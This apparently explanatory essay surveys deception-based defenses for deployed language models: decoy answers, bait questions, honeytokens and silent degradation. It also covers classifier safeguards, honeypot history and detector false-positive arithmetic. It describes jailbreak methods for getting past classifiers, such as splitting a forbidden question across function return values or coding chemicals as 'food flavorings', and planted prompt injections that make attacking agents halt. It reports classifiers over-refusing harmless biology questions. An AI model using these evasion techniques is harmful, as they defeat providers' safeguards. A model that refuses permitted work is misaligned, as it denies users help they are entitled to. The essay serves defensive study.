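# Honeypots, Decoy Answers and Canaries as Defenses for Deployed Language Models

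## What decoy and tagged answers are

When a user appears to be attacking a publicly available large language model, the model usually refuses to answer. Some researchers and providers have tried concealment instead. A *decoy answer* looks like what the user asked for but is false, useless or deliberately vague. A *tagged answer* has normal content and a hidden mark that lets the provider recognize or trace it later. Both borrow from the *honeypot* of network security, a fake system or resource with no legitimate use, so that any contact with it is suspicious. AI developers also use "honeypot" for tests that tempt a model to misbehave, as in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), where the bait was a chance to cheat on a hacking exercise. The techniques described here are aimed at users instead.

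Suppose someone asks a model how to get past two-factor authentication, the second check (often a code sent to a phone) that protects an account even if its password has leaked. The person may be a thief, a security tester under contract, or the account's owner, locked out after losing their phone. The provider can respond in at least six ways.

| Response | What the person receives |
|---|---|
| Refusal | A statement that the model will not help with this |
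| Visible fallback | An answer from a weaker model, with a notice that the provider has switched models |
| Decoy answer | "Sure, here is the procedure," then a page of technical-looking steps that open nothing |
| Bait question | General remarks on how such codes work, then a question: which service is it, and whose account? |
| Tagged answer | The same general remarks, worded in a pattern that the provider can detect later |
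| Silent degradation | What looks like the model's best effort, from a model that the provider has weakened for this request |

Only the first two make clear to the user what has happened. A *bait question* is a follow-up designed so that the user's reply reveals harmful intent, and it works best if it looks like ordinary helpfulness. *Silent degradation* means lowering the quality of the model's work for certain requests without telling the user. The answer may be no worse than one from a *visible fallback*, in which case the only difference is that the user isn't told.

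Any of these replies can also contain a honeytoken or a canary. A *honeytoken* is a single fake item, such as a password or a file, that raises an alarm when someone uses it. If the decoy above included a fake administrator's login, an attempt to log in with it would trigger the alarm. A *canary* is a unique planted string or detail whose later appearance shows that something leaked or that someone reused it.

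The attacks are mostly of two kinds. A *jailbreak* is a prompt or conversation built to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, here usually without the provider's permission. Each of the distiller's requests may be harmless on its own, but collecting the answers in bulk harms the provider.

### The safeguards around a deployed model

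A user of a commercial model rarely deals with the model alone. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) describes a system that adds two classifiers, which are smaller models trained to recognize harmful content. One reads the user's prompt, the other reads the reply while the main model is still producing it, and either can block the exchange.

This arrangement can miss replies that look harmless until they are read next to the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces the pair with a classifier that judges the reply together with the prompt. This takes more computation, so the paper adds a lighter first stage that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones, about a tenth of traffic in one version, to a more accurate second stage. The first stage can flag exchanges on weak suspicion because users don't notice the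 escalation. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the model's internal activations. On real traffic, this system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, compared with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported for theirs.

That figure counts attackers and everyone else together. A *false positive* is a harmless request or user that the system flags as malicious. How many of the flags are false depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of all requests or users that are malicious. Out of a million exchanges, the system would flag about 500. If only 50 of the million were malicious, at least 450 of the flags would be mistakes, even if the classifier had performed well in the laboratory.

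The model sits between the classifiers and has its own training to refuse. OpenAI treats this training as one of several layers and tests it separately. It has also trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a broader range of requests from a *flagged user*, someone an automated detector has marked, rightly or wrongly, as a possible attacker.

The remaining layers work more slowly. Logs matter because an attacker can spread a task over many conversations, none of them alarming by itself. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company keeps data for 30 days, beginning with its Claude Fable 5 model, because monitors need to correlate activity across sessions and accounts. The last layer is account enforcement. Anthropic advises developers who build products on its models to warn, throttle or suspend people who repeatedly break the rules. Developers can also choose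 to send Anthropic a scrambled identifier for each customer. Without one, the provider may see only the developer's account, which thousands of people may use, so a "flagged user" may not be a single person.

The defenses act at different points in this chain, and visible fallback starts with a classifier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, which describes the model's tests and safeguards, its new classifiers trigger on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and work that would speed up frontier AI development. In Anthropic's apps, the request then goes to an older Claude Opus model, and the user is told which model answered. Developers using the API get a block by default, along with the category of reason, but can opt in to the fallback.

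Decoy answers replace the model's reply, and two research systems do this at different stages. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes ProAct, which waits until the model has refused. A second model then writes a fake reply that looks like a successful jailbreak, working from a short summary of the request so that it is less likely to produce anything harmful accidentally. A third model judges whether the fake is convincing and sends it back for revision if not. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that intervenes earlier. It estimates how likely a query is to be malicious and answers normally if the estimate is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it responds with delays and vague remarks that grow into more elaborate misdirection as the conversation goes on.

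A bait question needs a component in addition to the main model. In *Active Honeypot Guardrail System*, Wu, Wang and Liao (2025) trained a small "bait model" to write the questions. A separate filter rewrites the main model's reply to remove anything a person could act on. The rewritten reply can itself be a decoy under the definition above, because the filter is meant to make an attacker think the question was partly answered.

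The provider adds tags while the model is generating a reply or just before sending it. The tags are useful only if the text later turns up somewhere the provider can inspect.

Silent degradation can act on the model itself. For one class of requests to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic at first planned to use "prompt modification, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning" (quoted by the software developer Willison, 2026). This means the provider rewrites the instructions, pushes the model's internal activations in a chosen direction, or adjusts a small part of its weights.

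### Why refusal alone may not be enough

A refusal is honest and takes little effort to produce, and the locked-out owner learns from it to try the service's help desk. The objection is that the thief learns just as much from it.

Zhao and colleagues make the argument most clearly. An attacker working by trial and error needs to know whether each attempt worked, and a refusal shows immediately that it didn't. Automated jailbreaks repeat this process in a loop. One program sends a prompt, a judge (usually another language model) scores the reply, and the attacking model uses the score to rewrite the prompt. The loop ends when the judge reports success, so a decoy can end it early if the judge scores the fake answer as a success.

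They express the defender's aim as a formula. Let *A*(*r*) be 1 if the attacker's judge accepts reply *r* as harmful and 0 if not, and let *T*(*r*) be 1 if the reply really is harmful and 0 if not. The attacker wants to maximize *T* but can observe only *A*. The defender therefore looks for replies that maximize the expected value of *A*(*r*) × (1 − *T*(*r*)), which equals 1 only when the judge accepts the reply as harmful and the content is harmless. A refusal scores 0 because the judge doesn't accept it as harmful, and a successful jailbreak scores 0 because its content really is harmful. The difference between *A* and *T* also affects any published *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that a judge scores as having obtained the harmful content, because a judge that a decoy can fool will count the decoy as a success.

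Results from Zhao and colleagues give some indication of how much refusals help an attacker. They ran PAIR, an automated attack of the kind just described, against a filter that refuses suspicious prompts. Of the attacks that eventually succeeded, 12% had done so by the first step, 26% by the second, 36% by the third, 80% by the fourth and 100% by the fifth. The last figure is 100% because the table leaves out attacks that never succeeded.

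If the attacker's attempts had all been equally good, at least three fifths of the successes within five steps would have come by the third step. Only 36% did, so later prompts were evidently better than earlier ones. It is unclear whether the refusals caused the improvement, because the experiment had no comparison group that rewrote its prompts without seeing the replies.

Some evidence suggests that plain blocking can also hold up under a long search. Cunningham and colleagues paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most or all of a set of forbidden questions. Against the older two-classifier design, testers found four that got substantially detailed answers to every question, after an average of 27 hours each. Against the final system, they spent more than 1,700 hours and found none that got all eight answers at the level of an undefended model. Feedback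 helps an attacker little when nearly every variation fails. However, outside the paid program, experts with automated tools did break an intermediate version. The case for decoys is thus strongest where detection is mediocre and the attacker can make many attempts.

The other complaint is that a refusal yields little evidence about who is asking and why. Wu and colleagues point out that people who jailbreak a model over several turns usually begin with innocent background and narrow toward the harmful request. A system that waits for something to refuse learns about intent only at the end, and it learns little even then, since the thief and the locked-out owner may both respond to a refusal by rephrasing. A well-chosen question might distinguish them, but Wu and colleagues have not yet shown that it does. Their test set contained only attacks, so they could measure how attackers respond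 to bait but not whether innocent people respond differently.

Li and colleagues also want deception to use up the attacker's time and computing budget while a "Forensic Tracker" studies the conversation for patterns. Their HoneyTrap is therefore built to keep the attacker talking, whereas Zhao and colleagues want ProAct to make the attacker leave early, satisfied with a fake answer. A provider has to choose between these goals, because if a decoy convinces the attacker to stop, the provider can't collect more evidence from the conversation.

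Both designs assume that the attacker takes the reply at face value. An *adaptive attacker*, who knows about the defense and changes tactics in response, has no reason to do so.

### Three distinctions

Arguments about these defenses easily become confused, because "deceiving the user" can mean giving someone a false procedure or adjusting the word frequencies in a true one. The defenses differ in whether the content is false or genuine with a hidden mark, whether the provider has disclosed the policy publicly or kept it secret, and whether the measure applies to everyone or only to users a detector has flagged.

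| Defense | Content | Policy | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None, or an explanation | Normally disclosed | Anyone who crosses the line, which may be stricter for flagged users |
| Visible fallback | Genuine, from a weaker model | Disclosed, with a notice each time | Flagged requests |
| Decoy answer | False or empty | Either | Flagged requests or users |
| Bait question | Genuine or vague, with a concealed purpose | Either | People under suspicion but not yet flagged |
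| Tagged answer | Genuine, with a hidden mark | Either | Everyone, or flagged users |
| Silent degradation | Worse than the model could give | Either | Flagged requests or users |

The division by content is clearest when the mark is a choice among equally good words, and less clear when it is an invented detail. A made-up reference number in an otherwise sound answer is a canary, but also a small falsehood that may matter to a reader who relies on it.

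Silent degradation, in which a model is weakened without the user being told, doesn't fit well in either category. Even if nobody planted an error, the user receives mistakes that the full-strength model would not have made and has no reason to look for them.

A provider can disclose that it sometimes gives decoys without saying when it does. The original limits on Claude Fable 5 were disclosed in the system card but hidden from the people they affected. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then decided to make them visible. Disclosures also vary in how specific they are. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a line from Anthropic's Usage Policy that says the company may "block or modify model outputs" when a user's input breaks the rules. That could mean anything from deleting a paragraph to fabricating the whole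 answer.

A provider can apply these measures to a flagged request or to a flagged user. ProAct applies them to requests, so anyone who asks something the model refuses gets a decoy, including a security tester whose question the model should have answered. An ordinary refusal would irritate the tester, but a decoy may lead them to believe a false procedure. A flag on a user stays in place in later conversations, so the provider might treat even their questions about cooking or tax more strictly, depending on how broadly it applies the flag.

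Bait questions are the most widely applied of the measures that depend on suspicion, because they are meant to produce evidence when there is not yet enough. Wu and colleagues begin by sorting queries into thirteen sensitive domains, which include malware and indiscriminate weapons but also legal advice, political information and health consultation.

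## What decoys have achieved in network security

Bait questions reach many people who have done nothing wrong. Network defenders have used bait for decades and rarely had this problem, because they could put it where innocent people had no reason to go.

### Berferd and the first honeypots

In *Honeypots*, Spitzner (2003) credits Clifford Stoll and Bill Cheswick of AT&T Bell Laboratories with introducing the idea of honeypots. In the 1980s, Stoll found an intruder with a system manager's privileges on his computers. He wrote that he and his colleagues deliberately stayed open to the attacks while they studied them.

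Cheswick (1992), in *An Evening with Berferd*, describes adding fake services and a bogus password file to his company's internet gateway. Anyone who cracked the passwords in the file would read "why are you wasting your time". In January 1991 someone tried to use a famous hole in the mail software to get a copy of the real password file. The hole on this machine was a fake that forwarded the intruder's commands to Cheswick, who emailed the intruder the bogus file.

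A few days later the intruder came back and tried to create an account under a variation of the name "Berferd", which he had found in the file. Cheswick didn't want to let him in, so he simulated the computer by hand. He decided as he went along that the machine was badly run, terribly slow and inconsistent. Berferd put up with this and tried several times to erase every file on the machine.

Cheswick and his colleagues then built a closed-off area with a believable file system, called the Jail, and recorded what Berferd did there. Only three of the hundred or so sites that Berferd attacked from the Jail noticed, but Cheswick could offer the victims a log. Catching Berferd was harder, because the trace took weeks and led to the Netherlands, where hacking was then legal.

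Cheswick concluded that the Jail was "not worth the effort", since it was too hard to get right and never quite secure. He had hoped the deception would take more of Berferd's time than his own, but admitted that Berferd won that contest in the long run. A colleague built a dedicated bait machine, but it never attracted anyone interesting. A language model can now do the improvising that wore Cheswick out, which is part of the appeal of systems like HoneyTrap, but automation is less help with his question about what the deception was for.

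In *HoneyTokens*, a mailing-list post of February 2003, Spitzner complained that the idea of deception had overshadowed the value of honeypots for detection, which he considered more important. He wrote that an organization's other security systems might produce 5,000 alerts a day, while a honeypot in the same place might produce 5 or 10, most of them worth acting on. These figures were illustrative and he gave no measurements, but the reasoning is sound because nobody has an authorized reason to use a honeypot.

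In a paper for Symantec (2003), Spitzner applied the same principle to honeytokens, a term he credited to Augusto Paes de Barros. His best-known example is a hospital database containing a fake record for a patient called John F. Kennedy. Hundreds of employees may be allowed to use the database, and it is complicated to work out who should see which record. But no doctor is treating this patient, so an employee who opens the record is probably snooping.

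Honeytokens can also show where a leak began. Spitzner suggested planting an email in each executive's mailbox with a login for a fake finance server, using a different password each time. An attempt to log in would then reveal whose mail the intruder had been reading. Stoll had already gone further by planting documents that gave a postal address where readers could write for more. Spitzner didn't regard a triggered honeytoken as proof of malice, because an employee who set one off might just be confused. The organization would need other evidence to find out.

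### Honeywords and the chance of catching a thief

*Honeywords* (Juels and Rivest, 2013) turned the honeytoken into a scheme whose detection rate can be calculated. A well-run website stores a scrambled version of each password, called a hash. A thief who steals the file of hashes can guess passwords on his own computer, hash each guess until one matches, and then log in as the user without raising suspicion.

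Under the honeyword scheme, a site stores *k* hashes for each account, one of the real password and the rest of invented passwords called honeywords. A separate, well-protected server called the honeychecker stores only the position of the real password in each list. When someone logs in, the site hashes what they typed and compares it with the account's list. If nothing matches, it is an ordinary wrong password. If a hash matches, the site checks the match's position with the honeychecker. A match in the wrong position sets off an alarm, because the most likely explanation is that someone has stolen the file of hashes and cracked it.

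Suppose the thief cracks all *k* hashes and can't tell which password is real. He picks the right one with probability 1/*k*, so the chance of catching him is 1 − 1/*k*. For the recommended *k* = 20, that is 95%. If he tries two accounts, his chance of getting away with both is 1 in 400.

The calculation depends on the fakes being as plausible as the real password. Juels and Rivest call a scheme ε-flat if the best possible thief picks the real password with probability ε. The chance of catching him on each account is then at least 1 − ε. With perfect fakes ε is 1/*k*, but it can be much higher. If a site makes honeywords by changing the last three letters of "57*flavors" at random, a thief who sees "57*flavrbn" and "57*flavctz" beside it will know which one a person chose. One remedy is for the site to add three random digits to every new password, so that the real ending is as arbitrary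 as the fake ones.

Unconvincing fake passwords can still catch a thief who wants many accounts. If he could pick the real password three times out of four, each account he tried would have a 25% chance of raising an alarm. Over ten accounts, the chance of at least one alarm would be 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%, if his guesses were independent.

Honeywords can still cause false alarms, since a user might mistype her password and enter a honeyword by accident. When the passwords in a list differ only in their final digits, Juels and Rivest suggest spacing those endings by multiples of 13, so that mistyping one digit or swapping two adjacent digits can never turn the real password into a honeyword. Deliberate false alarms are harder to prevent. Someone who knows a user's password might guess a similar honeyword and enter it to set off the alarm, perhaps forcing everyone on the system to choose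 new passwords. To reduce this risk, the design Juels and Rivest recommend can ignore the honeywords closest to the real password, but with 100 stored passwords per account, this lowers the chance of catching a thief from 99% to 90%.

A decoy answer must be as plausible as a honeyword, but it is easier to check undetected. The thief can find out whether a password is real only by trying to log in, and logging in with a honeyword triggers the alarm. Someone who suspects a chatbot's answer is false can often check it in a textbook or with another model without the provider knowing.

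### Experiments with human attackers

*The Tularosa Study*, by Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, describes the largest controlled test of decoys on professionals. The researchers recruited more than 130 red teamers, people whom organizations pay to find weaknesses in their networks by attacking them. Each worked alone on a copy of the same simulated company network, which had 50 real machines. Some participants' networks also contained 50 decoys, which responded to scans much like real machines, but every attempt to break into them failed. Separately, the researchers warned some participants that the network might contain deception. This produced four groups, including one that had a warning but no decoys.

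*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyzed results for 123 of the 139 participants. The researchers had left several machines open to EternalBlue, a well-known attack on Windows, and measured its use, among other things. They replayed the recorded traffic through an intrusion detector and counted its EternalBlue alerts for real machines. They also counted the successful break-ins that participants reported during the day.

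| Group | People | EternalBlue alerts on real machines, mean | Break-ins reported, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 3.87 | 8.4 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 3.82 | 4.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.90 | 2.3 |
| Decoys and warning | 30 | 0.87 | 1.9 |

Decoys clearly hindered participants. The direction of the difference in the last column is more reliable than the exact values, because the paper also gives a combined mean of 1.4 for the two decoy groups, which can't be right if their separate means were 2.3 and 1.9. Other results support this conclusion about decoys. On networks with decoys, 52% of the commands that contained an address named a decoy. Six participants on those networks left evidence of copying valuable files, compared with 13 on networks without decoys. That difference narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.055),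 although the paper's discussion treats it as significant.

The decoys were also good alarms. Every participant who faced them set one off before reporting a successful break-in on a real machine.

The group that had both decoys and a warning made the least progress on several measures, which suggests that decoys don't have to be secret to work. Its members aimed an attack tool at twice as many decoys as the unwarned group did (3.42 on average, against 1.7). They also touched their first decoy sooner, after 12 minutes instead of 21. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues considered whether the warning had made the decoys worse at delaying people, and concluded that participants had gone looking for the deception. One participant wrote, "I think I wasted a lot of time looking for the deception."

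The warning also had disadvantages for the defender. Only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the unwarned, so the warned participants may have been better at recognizing a dead end. The unwarned group also had nearly three times as many failed EternalBlue attempts as any other group, apparently because people blamed themselves or their tools and kept retrying.

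Warning participants about decoys when there were none had no statistically significant effect, though some participants blamed deception that didn't exist. One, who had spent most of the day on false leads, wrote, "This network was filled with deception." Only one person in the study correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for decoys.

The study suggests that a chatbot provider might be able to disclose its use of decoys without making them useless. But the red teamers had one day and one assigned network, and they faced no penalty for being caught. Unlike them, an attacker who learns that a chatbot sometimes gives false answers can switch to another one. The study also couldn't measure false alarms, because everyone on the network was there to attack it.

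### Language models as attackers

Some attackers now leave much of this work to AI agents, in which a language model plans the attack and runs the tools. *Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) describes defenses that exploit these agents' weaknesses. One is to plant misleading text where an agent would read it, such as in logs, configuration files and hidden comments in web pages, to conceal valuable targets or lead the agent in circles. Another is to use honeytoken passwords that people and models copy differently, so the copied version reveals whether a person or a model took the password. Over 20 runs of one trial, an agent given a folder called "private_docs" containing 250 nested folders consistently went down to the last one.

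In a complete test, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues ran PentestGPT, an attack agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o, against 11 practice machines, three times on each with the defense and three times without. When a machine contained ten planted pieces of deceptive text, the agent never found a way in, which they describe as a 100% success rate. But even without the defense, the agent never broke into four of the 11 machines, so the defense made a visible difference on seven. GPT-4o is also far weaker than current models.

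A newer comparison, "Honeyquest for LLMs", tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai ran it, and the company summarizes it in *Hacking the Hackers* (2026). Each model saw 174 samples of the kind of material an intruder collects, such as file listings and web server responses, and marked what it would attack. The models made 10,962 decisions in total, which works out to three passes through the samples per model. The researchers compared these decisions with the answers of 47 human red teamers from an earlier study by Kahlhofer and colleagues.

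The models fell for the traps 78.5% of the time and the humans 37%. Recognizing a trap did little to stop the models, which still attacked 73% of the traps they identified in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 voiced suspicion in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of the traps, while Llama 4 Maverick voiced suspicion in only 10% and fell for 68%.

These numbers probably overstate how easily traps fool the models. The test was a questionnaire, so marking a trap had no consequences and the models had little reason to be selective. They also found 77.6% of the real weaknesses, compared with 44% for the humans, which suggests they may simply have marked more of everything. A security vendor also has an interest in the result.

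When humans saw bait, they chose real weaknesses 22% less often. The models showed no significant reduction; they took the bait and went for the real target as well. *Hacking the Hackers* therefore recommends using decoys as alarms and advises against relying on them to draw an AI attacker away.

Live attacks give some support to this advice. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentTrap, which puts decoys beside a vulnerable part of a website but leaves that part within reach. It lowered the attackers' success rate only from 95.8% to 79.2%. In the paper's own system, a language model reads the application's code before an attack and plans fake pages and credentials. If a visitor touches one, a router sends all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the site, where even a working attack does not harm the original.

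They tested this on 40 known web vulnerabilities and instructed the attacker to be skeptical of convenient shortcuts. Claude Opus 4.8 compromised the real site in 26 of the 40 tasks without the defense and in 5 with it. ARTEX, an attack system that criminals and spies were using within weeks of its release in July 2026, succeeded in 20 tasks without the defense and in none with it, although only 31 of its defended runs were valid. The cleanest test used 20 new vulnerabilities that had played no part in the design, and the defense reduced ARTEX's successes from 15 to none.

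In about half of its runs against decoys, ARTEX successfully attacked the copy instead of the real application. It also reported a planted fake secret as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, which would have given its operator false information. Preparing the decoys typically cost between $2.00 and $2.40 per application, a great improvement on the evenings Cheswick spent on his.

This evidence about decoys is limited in two ways. First, the router could also identify attackers without decoys, when a visitor sent a recognizable attack to a part of the site that the planner had marked as risky. Roh and colleagues had no comparison group that used only this detection, so it is unclear how much the decoys contributed. Second, the attacker did not share its connection with other visitors. On a public website, the router would have to recognize the same visitor from one request to the next, and an attacker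 who changed address would look like a new visitor.

Planted text can also stop an agent outright. Tracebit, another security company, put instructions next to passwords and keys stored on Amazon's cloud service, telling any model that read them to do something its developers had forbidden. The text could be a request for help making anthrax or, for Chinese models, a mention of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Schneier (2026) reports in *Prompt Injections for Defense* that this often made the attacking agent shut down. It doesn't work on models without such restrictions, which attackers can run on their own computers. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues had earlier found a similar trick useful. But most of their other techniques became less effective when they phrased the planted text as commands to the model, often because the model recognized the manipulation.

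An agent's expectations also matter, but the evidence on their effect conflicts. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues gave the attacking model a description of their defenses and told it to avoid them. The defenses' success rate fell from 84% to about 1%, but the model treated 94% of harmless material as a trap, which would make it nearly useless as an attacker. A combination of several detectors did better, wrongly rejecting 25% of harmless material and missing 14% of the traps. At that rate, an agent that met ten traps would have a 78% chance of falling for at least one. *Rouxii* (2026), a more recent study, found that a prompt about deception made the same AI attackers far more successful against widely used honeypots.

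### Fake model servers

Defenders have also begun to set up decoys that look like language models. Many people run models on their own machines with software such as Ollama, and some leave the server open to the internet, where a stranger can use it for free or look for a way into the rest of the network. A fake server lets defenders see who is looking for these open servers.

*OllamaDrama* (2026), which presents one such honeypot, describes an earlier system, HIVE-AI, that imitated five services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic. HIVE-AI recorded 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days at a single site. Vectoral ran 14 decoy servers for four weeks and counted 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Requests for generated text came from only about 6% of those addresses.

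Most visitors to a fake model server check what is there and leave without trying to use a model. Some may be researchers making an inventory of the internet. Contact with the decoy shows that someone is scanning, but to learn what visitors would do with a model, the operator has to keep the few hundred who stay interested, which requires convincing replies. HIVE-AI's designers used a language model to analyze the logs, so they also had to protect it from instructions that an attacker could hide in a request.

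### Where the comparison breaks down

The successes above depend on Spitzner's principle that nobody has a legitimate use for the bait. One of Cheswick's traps did not meet this condition at first. It was on "finger", a service that gave out information about a computer's users, and it received about a dozen requests a day, most of them legitimate. He began to answer general requests properly and kept the alarm for requests about accounts he had invented, which legitimate users had no reason to make.

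A public chatbot has few places that legitimate users have no reason to visit. An unadvertised fake model server is one, but the real service exists so that people will ask it questions. A thief, a security tester and a locked-out owner all type the same request. In a network, touching the decoy is the evidence against a person, whereas a chatbot provider has to suspect someone from the words of a request before producing the decoy. If attackers are rare, many of the people who receive a decoy will be innocent.

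A honeytoken inside a decoy answer doesn't reliably identify attackers, even if the provider waits to see who uses it. The fake login in Spitzner's email catches a person who has been reading someone else's mail, whereas a chatbot gives its fake login to a person who asked for help and appeared to receive it. A security tester with permission to test the system would try the login in good faith and set off the same alarm as a thief.

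## How a system decides that a user is an attacker

To send decoys only to attackers, a provider first needs a way to identify them. It can judge a single message, a whole conversation, or an account's behavior over weeks. An attack is harder to hide from a detector that has more context, but misjudging an account does more damage than misjudging a message.

### Messages, conversations and accounts

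The simplest detector reads one message and labels it harmful or harmless. Several companies offer small models trained for this job. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compares such products with general-purpose frontier models instructed to classify the same prompts. The general models did better than all the specialized products, including Meta's Llama Guard 4. But running a frontier model on every message is expensive, so providers tend to screen traffic with a cheaper detector and send only suspicious messages to a larger model.

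A detector that reads messages separately is also easy to fool. Testers working with Cunningham and colleagues split a forbidden question into pieces, hid them as the return values of functions scattered through a program, and asked the model to assemble and answer the question. Others told the model to refer to chemicals as "food flavorings", so that a classifier reading only the reply did not flag it. When the classifier read the prompt and the reply together, testers found about 9 serious vulnerabilities per million queries, compared with 19 under the older design.

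OpenAI monitors whole conversations with GPT-6 Astra in two steps. A fast classifier flags anything about biology or cybersecurity, and a "safety reasoner", a model trained to apply OpenAI's list of threats, then decides whether to block the reply. The first step only detects the topic, so it also flags harmless users, such as a nurse asking about an infection. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the model's internal activations and can pause a reply partway through for a separate check. If the check finds nothing harmful, the reply resumes after a short delay.

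OpenAI gives a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human one, to accounts that cross certain risk thresholds. It looks for patterns such as repeated attempts to chain software exploits. It may then monitor the account more closely, restrict it, ban it, or switch on GPT-6 Astra's stricter refusals for flagged users. In cybersecurity, the model then refuses most of the "dual-use" requests (those with both harmful and legitimate uses) that it normally answers. OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

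### Why most flags can be wrong

All of these detectors face a problem that Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out for computer networks. A developer can measure how often a detector flags known attacks and how often it flags known harmless activity. The person who receives an alarm needs to know something else, which is how likely it is that this alarm is right. Bayes' theorem connects them. If *M* means that a conversation is malicious and *F* that the detector flags it, then

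P(*M* | *F*) = P(*M*) × P(*F* | *M*) / [P(*M*) × P(*F* | *M*) + P(not *M*) × P(*F* | not *M*)]

In Axelsson's example, a small office network produces a million log records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms are false. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, about 98% are false. Missing some intrusions has much less effect on this share. A detector that catches only 70% of intrusions, and wrongly flags one harmless record in 100,000, has 42% false alarms. Axelsson concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms is what limits a detector in practice.

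When few of a chatbot's conversations are malicious, even an accurate detector can flag mostly harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 conversations are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It flags 95 malicious conversations and about 5,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. If the provider sent a decoy to everyone flagged, it would deceive more than 50 innocent people for every attacker. Catching all 100 attackers would barely change this, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.05% instead would raise the share of correct flags to 16%.

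Using odds can make a detector's contribution easier to see. Before the flag, the odds that a conversation is malicious are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. The detector is 190 times as likely to flag a malicious conversation as a harmless one (0.95 / 0.005), a number called its likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds by 190 gives about 1 to 53. The flag is strong evidence, but the conversation is still probably harmless because the initial odds were so low.

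These base rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of models that try to predict misconduct by AI systems, works through a case in which 8% of user queries are malicious and finds that 44% of flags would be right. The formula gives that result for a detector that catches 90% of malicious queries and wrongly flags 10% of the others. The same detector would be nearly useless if only one conversation in 10,000 were malicious.

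A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which harmless activity it is tested on. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) studies detectors that look for AI agents under an attacker's control, not for malicious users, but the same arithmetic applies. One detector scored 0.879, meaning that it would rank a random attack above a random harmless run about 88% of the time. It still raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when attacks made up 2% of the runs. It wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs, but 39% of "hard negatives", which are harmless runs chosen as difficult cases. A false-positive rate measured on the general public may therefore be a poor guide to how often security testers are wrongly flagged.

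### How often deployed classifiers flag harmless requests

The lowest published figures come from classifiers with a narrow purpose. For example, Cunningham and colleagues report 0.05% for a system built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The new design doesn't account for all of the drop from 0.38%, because their own version of the older design flagged only 0.073%.

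The new system's first stage, a linear probe, escalated about 5.5% of traffic, more than a hundred times the share that the whole system refused. This does little harm when escalation only sends an exchange to a second classifier. But a provider that used the probe alone to trigger bait questions would ask them in about 55,000 of every million exchanges.

Classifiers with a broader purpose catch many more people. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it said the safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many exchanges, so this figure is not directly comparable with 0.05%, but the difference is still large. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it intentionally blocked almost all biology queries at launch because the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months.

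*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an outside study, tested Fable 5 and the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic exam set. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43 of the questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
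| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. The classifier blocked more questions about school biology than about virology, but with only 15 questions in each subject, the difference could be chance. The test also predates August 2026, when Anthropic retrained the classifier on rules that described harmless uses in more detail. Anthropic reported that biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model then fell by about 85% in its own tests.

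OpenAI's figures show a trade-off between refusing more harmful requests and refusing fewer harmless ones. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on. The system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 66 times as likely to refuse a forbidden request as a harmless one, and GPT-6 Astra only about 18 times as likely, so a refusal from GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence that something was wrong with the request.

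Secrecy may also affect the false positive rate. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi quotes Anthropic as saying that it could target hidden safeguards narrowly, with very few false positives, whereas visible ones are easier to work around and so have to catch more harmless requests.

### Who gets flagged

Systems block some harmless users by mistake and others on purpose. Besides the requests it wants to stop, Anthropic blocks many in a "safety margin" of similar requests that are probably fine. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, so a cybersecurity request has to look very clearly safe to get through.

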